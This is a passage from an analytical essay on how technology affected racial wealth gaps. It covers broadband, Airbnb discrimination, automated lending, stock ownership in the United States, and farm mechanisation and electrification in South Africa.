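The gap between Black and white adults in home broadband is ten points, the same as in 2024. It was 21 points in one survey in April 2009, but single surveys are unreliable. In 2006, the gap was 18 points in a February survey and 5 points in a March one. Two surveys in 2016 found gaps of 9 and 13 points, so the gap has probably narrowed little in the past decade. Black adults are now about as likely to have home broadband as white adults were in late 2012.

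A phone is enough for messages, banking and many job advertisements, but writing a long application, keeping a firm's accounts or taking an online course is much easier on a computer with a fast connection. The figures for devices are only a rough guide to such use, because some people may use their laptops just for films, while others without a laptop may use a computer at work or in a library. Neither Goldberg nor Pew gives the share of each racial group that works or studies online.

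The surveys also can't show how an internet connection affected earnings. Better-paid families are more likely to buy broadband, so any earnings gap between families with and without it would partly reflect who could already afford it. A convincing study would compare similar places that got fast connections at different times, as economists did for power lines, and report the results by race.

The gap in internet access could affect wealth through income. If home broadband raises a household's income by 5 per cent, and 82 per cent of white households and 72 per cent of Black households have it today, the gap would lower average Black income by about half of 1 per cent relative to white income. In 2009 the effect would have been about 1 per cent. Both effects are small compared with the existing income gap, but the harm to a particular family could be much larger, for example if a child cannot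 do schoolwork at home.

### Hiding race and revealing it

Buying online can prevent discrimination when the seller never learns who the customer is. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) cites research finding that Black car buyers paid more than white buyers at dealerships, and another study that found no racial difference in prices paid online. A hotel that takes bookings through Expedia likewise accepts whoever pays.

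Other websites reveal more about customers than a shop or hotel would need to know. On Airbnb, where people rent out homes or spare rooms for short stays, hosts could see a guest's name, and often a photograph, before deciding whether to accept. To test how hosts used this information, Edelman and colleagues messaged the hosts of about 6,400 listings in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington in July 2015, asking about a weekend some eight weeks away that the site showed as free. Each message came from one of twenty guest accounts, which had no photographs and were identical except for their names. Half the names were typical of white Americans and half of Black Americans.

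Hosts accepted about 50 per cent of the guests with white names and 42 per cent of those with Black names. The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive properties, for hosts who shared their home with guests and those who did not, and for hosts with one property or several. It was much smaller, and perhaps zero, among the 29 per cent of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest. A minority of hosts may therefore account for most of the discrimination. Because some names also suggest a poorer background, the experiment cannot fully separate race from class.

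Turning guests away cost the hosts money. Edelman and colleagues estimate the loss as

$$\text{lost revenue} = (1-\pi)(p-f)$$

where p is the price, f is Airbnb's fee and π is the chance of finding another guest. The median price was $163 and the fee was 3 per cent. If 59 per cent of hosts found a replacement, the average loss was $64. If only 38 per cent did, it was $98. The uncertainty comes from listings that disappeared from the site before the weekend in question.

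A loss of this size may not be enough to deter occasional hosts from discriminating, although economists have often argued that competition should reduce discrimination because discriminating loses money. The law may not deter them either, since most legal scholars, according to Edelman and colleagues, think civil rights laws do not cover many of Airbnb's small landlords.

### What Airbnb's changes achieved

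In 2018 Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before they accepted the booking. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) measures progress by the share of attempted reservations that succeed, using guests' perceived race. An earlier Airbnb report estimates that hiding photographs closed only about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests. This is not surprising, since the guests in the experiment had no photographs and their names alone put some hosts off.

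Airbnb has since relied more on reducing hosts' discretion. It made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them reserve a place without the host's approval, and reminded hosts about unanswered requests. Black guests tended to have fewer reviews, so the company also made it easier for people travelling together to receive them.

| Reservations in the United States | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
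| Success rate, white guests | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, Black guests | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Black failure rate divided by white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap in percentage points nearly halved, but the relative gap, calculated in the last row from the rates above it, shrank less. Black guests were 46 per cent more likely than white guests to have a reservation fail in 2021 and 37 per cent more likely in 2023. Most of the progress came from fewer failures for everyone. These are Airbnb's own figures, and they do not show how much each change contributed. Its *2024 update* (2024) was still on its website in September 2026.

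Airbnb's figures do not show whether hosts discriminated less in 2021, when the overall racial gap was 2.7 points, than in the experiment, which found a gap of 8 points. The company's rates combine reservations that need a host's approval with Instant Book reservations, which do not need it and are the majority. If two-thirds of each group's reservations were instant and had no racial gap, an overall gap of 2.7 points would mean a gap of about 8 points in the remaining third. In that case, hosts who still made the decision themselves might have been discriminating as much as before.

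Researchers disagree about whether websites should show more information or less. *Study: How new Airbnb nondiscrimination policy may be worse*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes experiments in which hosts accepted 58.2 per cent of guests with white names and 57.4 per cent of those with Black names once the guests had a review, even a negative one. The researchers argue that hiding information could worsen discrimination because hosts fall back on assumptions about race. Edelman and colleagues object that every guest starts without reviews, and that hosts who are biased against Black guests may also write worse reviews of them. Instant Book takes the decision away from the host, which avoids part of this dispute, but a guest who needs good reviews to qualify for it can still have trouble getting started.

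### Black hosts and the pricing tool

Discrimination against hosts affects wealth more directly than discrimination against guests, because renting out a room is a way to earn money from a home. Edelman's *Discrimination at Airbnb with Michael Luca* describes a comparison of New York City listings in which non-Black hosts charged about 12 per cent more than Black hosts for equivalent rentals. Zeng's *Navigating Racial Bias in the Sharing Economy* (2024) studied all American listings from 2015 to 2023 and found lower demand for similar places when the host was Black, Hispanic or Asian.

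If a white host charges $100 a night and a Black host gets $88 for the same room, the Black host earns $1,200 less over 100 nights. That difference, saved every year at a 3 per cent return, would grow to about $13,800 after ten years. This is substantial for one family, but the effect on average Black wealth is far smaller because few families are hosts. Black hosts made up about 7 per cent of Airbnb's hosts when Edelman and colleagues ran their experiment.

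INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* (2021) reports that white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts before Airbnb introduced a free pricing tool. Using the tool should have narrowed the gap by more than 71 per cent, but Black hosts were much less likely to adopt it, and the gap among all hosts grew.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If the tool adds $15 a day to the revenue of white hosts who use it and $23.60 to that of Black hosts who use it, the gap between users narrows by $8.60. But if 40 per cent of white hosts and 20 per cent of Black hosts use it, average revenue rises by $6 a day for white hosts and $4.72 for Black hosts. The overall gap grows by $1.28, even though the tool is free and helps its Black users more.

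### The price of a mortgage

For most families, a mortgage matters far more than income from renting out a spare room. Online mortgage lending has grown quickly. By the time of NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, 45 per cent of the country's largest mortgage lenders let people apply online or through an app. A lender that uses software to assess applications has no loan officer to treat a Black applicant coldly.

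It is usually hard to tell whether a lender charges someone more because of race or a higher risk of default. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoid much of this problem in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by studying loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-backed companies take on the risk of default and charge a standard fee for it, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price. Two borrowers with the same fee should therefore cost the lender about the same. If one of them is Black and pays a higher rate than the other, the risk of default does not explain the difference.

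Bartlett and colleagues find that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay more, by a total of over $450 million a year. The difference was about as large at fintech lenders, which rely on online applications and software, as at other lenders. In some years but not others, fintech lenders had smaller differences on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that helps people with small deposits.

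In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a house and 0.036 points more on refinancing, and put the yearly cost at $765 million. The published version gives a lower total, which is the better figure to use, but the draft's rates give a rough idea of the extra interest one family would pay.

On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6 per cent, an extra 0.079 points raises the monthly payment by about $15, from $1,799 to $1,814, or about $5,500 over the life of the loan. Bartlett and colleagues calculated in a 2018 draft that a difference of this kind has a present value of nearly 1 per cent of the loan, which is nearly $3,000 here. For a family that put down a tenth of the house price, this overcharge equals almost a tenth of the deposit.

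The total is small compared with the racial wealth gap. Black and Hispanic Americans owed about $2.25 trillion in 2019, so $450 million comes to about two cents a year for every $100 of debt. Being refused a mortgage could matter much more. If a $330,000 house rises in value by 3 per cent in a year, its owner gains $9,900, over fifty times the $183 that the higher rate costs. Owners also pay for taxes and repairs, and house prices can fall, but a family without a mortgage usually can't make this gain. According to slides by Bartlett and colleagues, the home ownership rate in 2017 was 43.0 per cent among Black Americans, 48.4 per cent among Hispanic Americans and 72.4 per cent among the majority groups.

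The 2019 draft by Bartlett and colleagues estimates that discrimination led lenders to reject 740,000 to 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers between 2009 and 2015, but it finds no discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders. This result is less secure than the finding about interest rates because the abstract of the published article does not repeat it.

### Pandemic loans to businesses

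The Paycheck Protection Program gives better evidence on who gets a loan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal government used it to lend $806 billion to small businesses through banks and other private lenders. The lenders chose which firms to serve, but they had almost nothing to lose if a firm failed, because the government guaranteed the loans and later forgave most of them.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Black business owners could have preferred to apply online, or their firms could have been in different industries and places. An earlier version of the paper compared firms in the same postal areas and industries with loans of similar size. Howell and colleagues also found that traditional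 banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their applications, which is harder to explain by owners' preferences for fintech companies.

Howell and colleagues give several reasons why automation might help Black-owned firms borrow. An online lender can serve firms far from any branch. Software also makes smaller loans profitable by reducing the cost of processing them. If a lender earns a 5 per cent fee and processing an application by hand costs $1,000, it loses money on any loan below $20,000. If software cuts the cost to $100, that threshold falls to $2,000. Many Black-owned firms sought small loans, so a loan officer who refused such applications because they were unprofitable would have turned many of these firms away without considering race.

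The other reason is that software leaves less room for a loan officer's prejudice. Black-owned firms were least likely to get loans from small and medium-sized banks, where personal judgement probably mattered most, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021). Fintech lenders also played a larger role in areas with more racial hostility, which suggests that prejudice, and not just processing costs, kept some firms from getting bank loans.

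These loans could affect wealth by keeping a business open. Much of the money went to wages, so owners did not become richer by the amount of the loan. But an owner whose firm closed could lose years of investment in equipment and customers. The loans probably had a positive effect on Black business wealth, but its size is unknown because a count of loans does not show how many firms survived because of them.

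### Why software approved fairly and still charged more

The government set the interest rate on pandemic loans, so lenders could only decide whether to lend. A fintech company earned a fee for each loan and had no financial reason to turn away a qualified Black business owner. Automation therefore reduced a kind of discrimination that made lenders lose business.

Mortgage lenders also set a price, and they profit from charging more to borrowers who are unlikely to go elsewhere. In the 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues suggest that software may identify borrowers who compare fewer offers or live where lenders compete less. Suppose these borrowers make up 30 per cent of a lender's white customers and 50 per cent of its Black customers, and the lender adds 0.4 percentage points to their rates. Black borrowers will then pay 0.08 points more on average than white borrowers, even if the software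 has no information about race. Removing prejudiced loan officers would not change this, but more competition or comparison shopping might.

This explanation fits the results, but the difference in rates alone does not prove it. Traditional lenders may also charge less to customers who bargain, which would help explain why their racial gap in rates was similar.

Pandemic loans are an unusually favourable test of automation because, unlike ordinary business loans, they did not require lenders to judge whether a borrower would repay. Software that predicts repayment from savings or credit history can pass on the effects of past exclusion, since Black families have less wealth to fall back on when income drops. The high refusal rate for Black applicants in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey covers many kinds of credit and does not compare automated lenders with others, so it cannot show whether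 the gains from automated pandemic lending lasted.

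## Who owned the shares: stock gains from computing and the internet

A family that owned shares in companies that profited from computers and the internet could gain from these technologies without using them. Studies of wages don't measure these gains.

### How future profits become wealth today

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. The simplest formula for the price is

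$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 next year, expect that payment to grow by 2 per cent a year, and require a yearly return of 7 per cent. The share then costs $100. If the company finds a use for computers that raises expected growth to 3 per cent, the price jumps to $125 as soon as investors believe the news, which may be years before most of the extra profit arrives.

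Suppose a share rises from $100 to $125 in a day. Whoever owned it that morning gains $25, while someone who buys it that afternoon can expect only an ordinary return of 7 per cent a year. If white families own more shares than Black families, the wealth gap in dollars widens that day, even if nobody's pay changes.

### Shares and houses

Derenoncourt and colleagues calculated what the average white and Black household owned between 1983 and 2019. The table gives their figures in 2019 dollars. Shares include those held through funds and retirement accounts.

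| Average household, 1983–2019 | White | Black | Percentage of white assets | Percentage of Black assets | White amount divided by Black amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $273,760 | $88,816 | 39 | 58 | 3.1 |
| Shares | $133,544 | $15,408 | 18 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Private businesses | $140,175 | $12,477 | 19 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Bonds, deposits and similar | $138,493 | $24,414 | 20 | 16 | 5.7 |
| Other property | $29,032 | $12,492 | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
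| Debt | $84,116 | $43,734 | 12 | 28 | 1.9 |

The economists say elsewhere that Black households hold nearly two-thirds of their wealth in housing, slightly more than the 58 per cent of assets given here. They also find that share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950.

This does not necessarily mean that the wealth ratio had to rise. The next table uses the same averages, minus debt, and changes only the prices of what each group already owned.

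| Change in prices | White wealth | Black wealth | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $630,900 | $109,900 | 5.7 | $521,000 |
| Shares double | $764,400 | $125,300 | 6.1 | $639,200 |
| Houses double | $904,600 | $198,700 | 4.6 | $706,000 |
| Houses rise 50%, shares rise 250% | $1,101,600 | $192,800 | 5.7 | $908,800 |
| The same, and private businesses also rise 250% | $1,452,100 | $224,000 | 6.5 | $1,228,100 |

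Rising house prices lower the ratio because the average Black household's home is worth 81 per cent of its net wealth, compared with 43 per cent for the average white household. Black owners also borrow more against their homes, which magnifies their gains and losses. In the fourth row, shares gain five times as much as houses and the ratio ends where it began, although the gap in dollars grows by three-quarters. The ratio rises only if shares outgain houses by a wider margin, or if private businesses gain value too.

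### Capital gains after 1980

Derenoncourt and colleagues did a similar calculation with actual prices. They fixed each group's holdings at their 1983 level and let only share prices change. The simulated white-to-Black wealth ratio rose by 40 per cent, to about 8 in 2019. When they let only house prices change, it fell to 4.7. When they let both change, it closely followed the real ratio, which was 6.6 in 2019.

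The close match is a little misleading because the simulation leaves out all saving and every purchase or sale after 1983, which may have offset one another. It also assumes that Black and white owners of the same kind of asset made the same percentage gain. The Cleveland Fed's *What Is behind the Persistence of the Racial Wealth Gap* (2019) cites a study by Gittleman and Wolff that supports this assumption for the 1980s and early 1990s. Later research on housing found lower gains for Black owners, partly because of forced sales. If those findings are right, the true difference in capital gains was larger than in the simulation.

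Black households made higher percentage gains than white households during the housing boom of 2001 to 2007 because they had borrowed more, but they then suffered especially heavy losses and foreclosures when prices fell.

Capital gains explain why the ratio rose after 1980, but a breakdown by Derenoncourt and colleagues shows that they explain much less of why it stopped falling.

| Effect on the wealth ratio, per year | 1950–1980 | 1980–2020 |
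|---|---|---|
| Saving, relative to existing wealth | −1.82% | −0.11% |
| Difference in capital gains | +0.10% | +0.32% |
| Total | −1.72% | +0.21% |

The total swung by 1.93 percentage points between the two periods, and 1.71 of those came from saving. Black incomes had stopped catching up, and the gap in saving rates had widened. Asset prices also affected the saving component, because when they raise wealth relative to income, saving adds a smaller percentage to that wealth. The capital-gains difference of 0.32 points a year raises the ratio by about 14 per cent over forty years.

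### Who owns shares now

In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, released on 9 October 2026, 19.0 per cent of all families owned shares directly, and their typical holding had risen by 83 per cent to $30,000 (Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Many more families own shares through funds or retirement accounts. Pew Research Center's *A booming U.S. stock market doesn’t benefit all racial and ethnic groups* includes these holdings in its figures by race, which come from the 2022 survey. The last row of the table multiplies the first row by the third.

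| Shares held directly or indirectly, 2022 | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families that own any | 66% | 39% | 28% |
| Median holding among owners | $67,800 | $16,500 | $24,500 |
| Average holding among owners | $568,100 | $80,400 | $97,400 |
| Average across all families | $374,900 | $31,400 | $27,300 |

A 10 per cent rise in share prices, which can happen in a few months, would therefore add about $37,500 to the wealth of the average white family and $3,100 to that of the average Black family. The $34,400 difference is not far below the $41,000 that forty years of equal pay would add to the average Black family's wealth in the earlier calculation for computers.

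In 1989, 11 per cent of Black families and 38 per cent of white families owned shares. The gap of 27 percentage points was the same in 2022. Black ownership had reached 36 per cent by 2001, so most of its growth came in the 1990s. Many new Black shareholders probably bought at high prices shortly before the crash in internet shares, while families who had owned shares since the early 1980s could lose a great deal and still have large gains.

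Most Black families own no shares, so the stock market can boom without adding to the median Black family's wealth. Household wealth in the United States rose by $6.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, largely because of gains on shares, according to PYMNTS's *US Household Wealth Reaches Record $180 Trillion* (2026). Yet median Black wealth fell by a quarter between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, according to Parker and Williams's *Black Wealth Fell by a Quarter. The Next Congress Must Respond* (2026). This figure calls for some caution, because Pew has removed DeSilver's analysis of median wealth, *How Household Wealth Varies by Race and Ethnicity in the U.S* (2026), pending further review.

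Asian households are more likely to own shares than any other group. Pew cites a 2021 Census Bureau survey in which 47 per cent of Asian households owned shares, bonds or mutual funds, compared with 35 per cent of white, 18 per cent of Black and 16 per cent of Hispanic households. In 2022 the median Asian family had $536,000 in total wealth and the median white family had $285,000. A single figure for "nonwhite" wealth would therefore hide both Asian families with large gains from technology and Hispanic and Black families with very small ones.

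Jobs explain part of the difference in ownership, since most families who own shares do so through a retirement plan. About 62 per cent of white families have one, compared with 35 per cent of Black and 28 per cent of Hispanic families. But Financial Health Network's *Wall Street to Main Street* found that one in three white households and one in seven Black households held investment accounts outside retirement plans in 2023, and that the racial differences remained after adjusting for age and income.

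### Computing, interest rates and market power

A rise in share prices while computers spread does not prove that computers caused it. The $100 share in the earlier example can reach $125 in at least three ways:

- Computers raise expected growth from 2 to 3 per cent.
- Interest rates fall, and investors accept a return of 6 per cent where they used to require 7.
- The company faces less competition or pays its workers less, and next year's payment rises from $5 to $6.25.

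Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson tried to separate these causes in *How the Wealth Was Won*. The shares of American companies outside finance gained $34 trillion after inflation between 1989 and 2017. The economists attribute 44 per cent of the gain to a shift of income towards shareholders, mostly at workers' expense. Economic growth accounts for 25 per cent, investors' greater willingness to bear risk for 18 per cent and lower interest rates for 14 per cent.

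Computing is not one of those categories. If computers caused all the growth but none of the shift towards shareholders, they produced a quarter of the gain. If they also caused the entire shift, for example by replacing workers or helping a few companies dominate their markets, they produced about 70 per cent. Both assumptions overstate computing's role, because growth also came from a larger workforce, and imports and weaker unions also held wages down.

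Share prices alone raised the simulated racial wealth ratio by 40 per cent after 1983. If computing accounted for between a quarter and 70 per cent of that effect, it raised the ratio by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. The true figure could be below 10 per cent if computers caused only part of the growth.

The cause of a share boom also matters because lower interest rates tend to raise house prices as well as share prices, which helps Black homeowners. Better software does little for house prices outside a few cities such as San Francisco. A share boom driven by technology should therefore raise the wealth ratio more than an equally large one driven by lower interest rates.

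### Founders, employees and inventors

Publicly traded shares may not capture the largest gains from a new technology. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argue in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that the arrival of computing lowered share prices in the early 1970s. Investors could see that computing threatened established companies, but the companies that would benefit were not yet on the market. On this account, much of the later gain went to people who owned the new companies before the public could buy shares.

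Black Americans owned few such companies. The average white household's stake in private businesses was 11 times the average Black household's, though that figure includes restaurants and shops as well as software firms. Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for part ownership, is a closer measure for technology start-ups. Companies with a Black founder received less than 0.5 per cent of American venture capital in 2023, according to Crunchbase, which tracks these deals, while Black Americans make up more than 12 per cent of the population. The figure alone does not show how often investors turned Black founders away or how often potential founders never started a company.

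Boerma and Karabarbounis, in *Reparations and Persistent Racial Wealth Gaps*, offer one reason why some Black families never start a business. In their model, families learn what to expect from risky investments through their own experience. Exclusion from labour and capital markets gave Black families less of that experience, so they remain more pessimistic about risky returns even after the barriers fall. The model reproduces the racial gaps in wealth, income and business ownership with past exclusion as the only cause. Derenoncourt and colleagues note that surveys show more pessimism among Black households. But a would-be founder without savings also has good reason to avoid a venture that will probably fail, whatever they believe about average returns.

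Young technology companies often pay employees partly in shares. If an engineer receives $20,000 of shares and they rise fiftyfold, they are worth $1 million, more than any plausible raise would add. In 2014, when Google first published the racial makeup of its American workforce, 61 per cent of its employees were white, 30 per cent Asian, 3 per cent Hispanic and 2 per cent Black. Those figures don't measure how much each group received in shares, and Google's early employees had already made their fortunes by then.

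Patenting also differed by race. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) followed children from New York City's public schools into adulthood. The share who became inventors named on patents was 1.6 per 1,000 among white children, 0.5 among Black children, 0.2 among Hispanic children and 3.3 among Asian children. Employers usually own the patents, so these figures are better evidence of who got inventing jobs than of who collected the profits.

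The gap in patents is older than computing. In *Violence and Economic Activity* (2014), the economist Lisa Cook estimates that violence against Black Americans between 1870 and 1940 prevented more than 1,100 patents. Black inventors received 726 patents in those years, which include the period when factories electrified.

### Earnings, returns or inheritance

Aliprantis, Carroll and Young (2026) argue in *The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap* that unequal earnings keep wealth unequal, and that differences in returns matter much less than all this suggests. In their model, households work, retire, die and leave money to the next generation, and Black households earn about 40 per cent less than white ones.

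In a standard model of saving, every household saves the same fraction of its lifetime resources, so if Black earnings were about 40 per cent lower, Black wealth would eventually be about 40 per cent lower too. The actual wealth gap is about 83 per cent. Aliprantis and colleagues show that the difference in earnings can produce a wealth gap of 74 per cent if bequests are treated as a luxury, which households care about more as they become richer.

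They used the model to test several changes.

| Change in the model | Effect on the gap in average wealth |
|---|---|
| Earnings become equal at once | Falls from 75% to 50% in 40 years and 37% in 100 years |
| A one-time transfer equalises wealth, but earnings stay unequal | Half the gap returns within 30 years and over 90% within a century |
| Black savers get half the market return, and earnings stay unequal | Rises from 74% to 78% in the long run |
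| Earnings become equal, but Black savers get a return 10% lower | Settles at 35% |

Aliprantis and colleagues call the effect in the third row negligible, but that depends on the measure. When the gap widens from 74 to 78 per cent, the ratio of white to Black household wealth rises by nearly a fifth, from 3.8 to 4.5.

The same problem affects their reading of recent history. They treat the wealth gap as stable because it shows no significant trend from 1962 to 2019. But they estimate that from 1989 it rose from 80 to 85 per cent, which takes the ratio from 5 to 6.7. They attribute this rise to an unusually low gap in 1992, while Derenoncourt and colleagues see a real increase caused by share prices. A few surveys, each with its own sampling error, can't settle which explanation is right, but a stable percentage gap is weak evidence against a rising ratio.

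The model also has only one kind of asset, so it cannot include a boom in which share prices rise faster than house prices. Such a boom resembles the one-time transfer in reverse. If the model is right, the effect of a single boom should fade over several decades, though a series of booms could keep the ratio high.

In *Can 'Baby Bonds' Eliminate the Racial Wealth Gap in Putative Post-Racial America?* (2010), William Darity and Darrick Hamilton argue that bequests and gifts within families explain more of the gap than any other factor, including education, income and household structure. One piece of evidence for this view is that white households are much wealthier than Black households with the same income.

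Aliprantis and colleagues reply that one year's income poorly predicts lifetime earnings, and that their model produces the same pattern. They also calculate that between the ages of 18 and 60, with interest at 3 per cent, white households receive on average $2.5 million more in earnings but only $0.4 million more in gifts and inheritances. Most studies they cite attribute 10 to 20 per cent of the wealth gap to such transfers.

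Comparing the $2.5 million difference in earnings with the $0.4 million difference in inheritances overstates the role of earnings, because families spend most of their pay on rent, food and other living costs. If heirs kept every inherited dollar, families would have to save 16 per cent of the extra earnings for earnings to add as much to the wealth gap as inheritances. Heirs spend some of their money too, so the true threshold is lower, but the contributions of the two sources are still much closer than the totals are.

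The earnings view fits the historical data best between 1950 and 1980, when Black incomes were catching up and the wealth ratio fell with almost no contribution from capital gains. After 1980, earnings can explain why the ratio stopped falling, but share prices more easily explain why it rose. Inheritance connects the two explanations, because a family that inherits shares can also gain from the next technology.

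How much each explanation matters also depends on which households one compares. In the model, equal earnings bring the gap between the median white and Black households below 15 per cent within 50 years, while the gap between the richest 1 per cent of each group takes 172 years to halve. Albuquerque and Ifergane, cited by Aliprantis and colleagues, attribute about a third of the racial wealth gap to differences in the top 1 per cent. Higher pay could therefore greatly help the typical Black family while average white wealth, raised by shares and private companies, stayed far ahead of average Black wealth.

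## South Africa: farm machinery and electrification under and after apartheid

South Africa's history helps show how far the American pattern depends on American institutions. As in the American South, white farmers replaced Black workers with machines, and the government later brought electricity to millions of Black homes. But Black South Africans were the majority, the law barred them from owning most of the land, and the political system changed in the 1990s. The results were still similar. Mainly landless workers lost jobs to machines, and electricity reached poor families but added little to their wealth.

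South African statistics classify people as Black (African), white, Coloured (of mixed ancestry) or Asian. The comparisons below are between Black and white people unless otherwise stated.

### Land laws and farm credit

The Natives Land Act of 1913 prohibited Black South Africans from buying or owning land outside "reserves" that covered about 7 per cent of the country, according to *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025). A second act in 1936 allowed the reserves to grow to about 13 per cent. Under apartheid, the system of racial laws in force from 1948 to the early 1990s, the reserves became "homelands". Tribal authorities controlled much of the land there, so families usually had no title to offer a bank as security.

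White farmers could mortgage their land, and the state-owned Land Bank lent to them on favourable terms. This credit is a common explanation for how they paid for tractors and combine harvesters, but *Mechanizing farming* (de Klerk, 1984), a study of maize farms, found that state policy was not a notable cause of mechanisation. A generous tax allowance for machinery began only in 1977, after most of the farms had mechanised, and almost all the farmers said it had made no significant difference.

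De Klerk thought inflation mattered more, because in the mid-1970s it rose above the interest rate on loans. If a farmer borrows 100 rand at 8 per cent while prices rise by 12 per cent, the 108 rand repaid a year later buys only what about 96 rand bought before. This helped anyone who could borrow, which in farming mostly meant white landowners. De Klerk's evidence also concerns changes in policy between 1968 and 1981. White farmers had enjoyed cheap credit for decades, so it may have enabled them to buy combines even though it could not explain why they bought them in those years.

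### Combines and weedkillers on maize farms

De Klerk surveyed 61 farms in six districts of the Western Transvaal, the country's main maize region in most years.

| Western Transvaal maize farms | 1968 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize area harvested by combine | 25–30% | about 95% |
| Crop area sprayed with weedkiller | 15% | about 95% |
| Average farm size | 664 hectares | 1,155 hectares |
| Seasonal workers in the six districts | about 105,000 | 40,000–45,000 |
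| Harvest jobs per 1,000 hectares, workers from elsewhere | about 100 | under 20 |
| Harvest jobs per 1,000 hectares, families living on the farms | 10 | 16 |

The number of seasonal workers fell by about 60 per cent. De Klerk attributes 37 per cent of the decline to combines, 32 per cent to weedkillers, 7 per cent to handling maize in bulk, and the remaining 24 per cent to reorganising the hand harvest, which needed no new machinery.

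As with American cotton, the machines spread more slowly because one task still needed many workers. Farmers delivered maize in 90-kilogram sacks and recruited men from the homelands to lift them. Once silos and bulk lorries replaced the sacks, a farmer with a combine no longer needed those men. The remaining seasonal work went increasingly to the wives and children of permanent workers.

De Klerk also asked whether machines pushed workers out or better jobs drew them away. Combines were cheaper than hand harvesting on any farm that produced more than 250 tonnes, and by 1968 about 90 per cent of the farms did. De Klerk concluded that the new technology was the main cause and that farmers were bound to switch eventually. But if combines already saved money in 1968, their cost does not explain why most farmers waited until between 1973 and 1977 to switch. In those years mines and factories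 were hiring, and farmers complained that they could not find reliable men. Mine recruits from one homeland, Bophuthatswana, rose from 6,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1976.

*Technological change and employment in South African agriculture* (De Klerk, 1983) found that few men seemed to have become unemployed because of farm machinery, but that women from Black rural areas generally could not find other work. Both conclusions rely on regional and national statistics, because the survey did not trace the people who had left.

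Permanent workers' wages rose by about 150 per cent after inflation between 1970 and 1981, although de Klerk warns that the 1981 figure may be too high. Families' total income from farm work still seems to have fallen, because fewer members of each family had permanent jobs.

The total area planted with maize hardly changed, so as farms grew larger, fewer farmers controlled the land. In the United States, mechanisation helped white farmers to buy land from Black owners. In the Western Transvaal, the law had already excluded Black buyers, so land passed from some white farmers to others. Black families, who already owned almost no land, lost wages and in some cases their homes on the farms.

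### Evictions from white-owned farms

The best national figures on people forced off farms come from a survey by the land-rights organisation Nkuzi and the research firm Social Surveys. Researchers visited 7,759 households in 75 communities and then interviewed 355 households that farm owners had evicted (Nkuzi, *Summary of Key Findings from the National Evictions Survey*, 2005). Marc Wegerif, Bev Russell and Irma Grundling published the full results as a book.

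An estimated 4.2 million Black South Africans left farms between 1984 and 2004, including 1.68 million whom owners or managers forced out. Evictions rose after apartheid ended, from an average of about 74,000 people a year between 1984 and 1993 to about 86,000 a year between 1994 and 2004. Only 1 per cent of evictions involved any legal process, although the new constitution required a court order.

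The survey does not show how many of these people lost their homes because of machines. More than two-thirds of the evictions were related to work, for example because the main earner had died or the farmer had dismissed a worker. If a farmer bought a combine and dismissed ten people, the survey would record only the dismissals. Farmers blamed drought, foreign competition, the end of state controls on farming and minimum wages. Evictions were highest in the drought years of 1984 and 1992, followed by 2003, when a minimum wage for farm workers took effect.

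The yearly figures are much less reliable than the total. They rise from 18,000 in 1991 to 180,000 in 1992, then fall to 7,000 in 1993. People were recalling events from up to 21 years earlier, and the lowest figures may be based on only a few families.

Laws passed in 1996 and 1997 gave people living on farms stronger rights to stay. According to Nkuzi, farmers commonly responded by employing fewer full-time workers and letting fewer people live on their land. American planters had a similar incentive in the late 1930s, when sharecroppers gained a larger claim on government payments. The South African laws can't fully explain the fall in farm employment, which began before they passed.

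Eviction destroyed some wealth directly. About 45 per cent of evicted households had owned livestock on the farm, but only 9 per cent owned any afterwards. Those who still had animals often had goats or poultry instead of cattle. The government's land reform programme was too small to offset the losses. By July 2005 it had given land or more secure tenure to about 164,000 households, while owners had evicted about 200,000 between 1994 and 2004.

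### Electricity for the former homelands

White commercial farms had electricity by the end of the 1980s, but more than two-thirds of Black households still had none in 1994. The new government promised electricity for everyone. Eskom, the national power company, connected homes at its own expense, and about 2 million households got electricity by 2001.

Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, published in its final form in 2011, studied 1,816 rural communities in the former homeland areas of KwaZulu-Natal province. A fifth of them received an Eskom project between 1996 and 2001. A simple comparison would be misleading because Eskom often started near existing lines, in places where men were losing jobs for other reasons. Dinkelman therefore used the slope of the land. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, so Eskom tended to connect flatter communities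 first. If slope affected employment only through electricity, then

$$\text{effect of electricity} = \frac{\text{difference in employment growth between flat and steep places}}{\text{difference in the share connected}}$$

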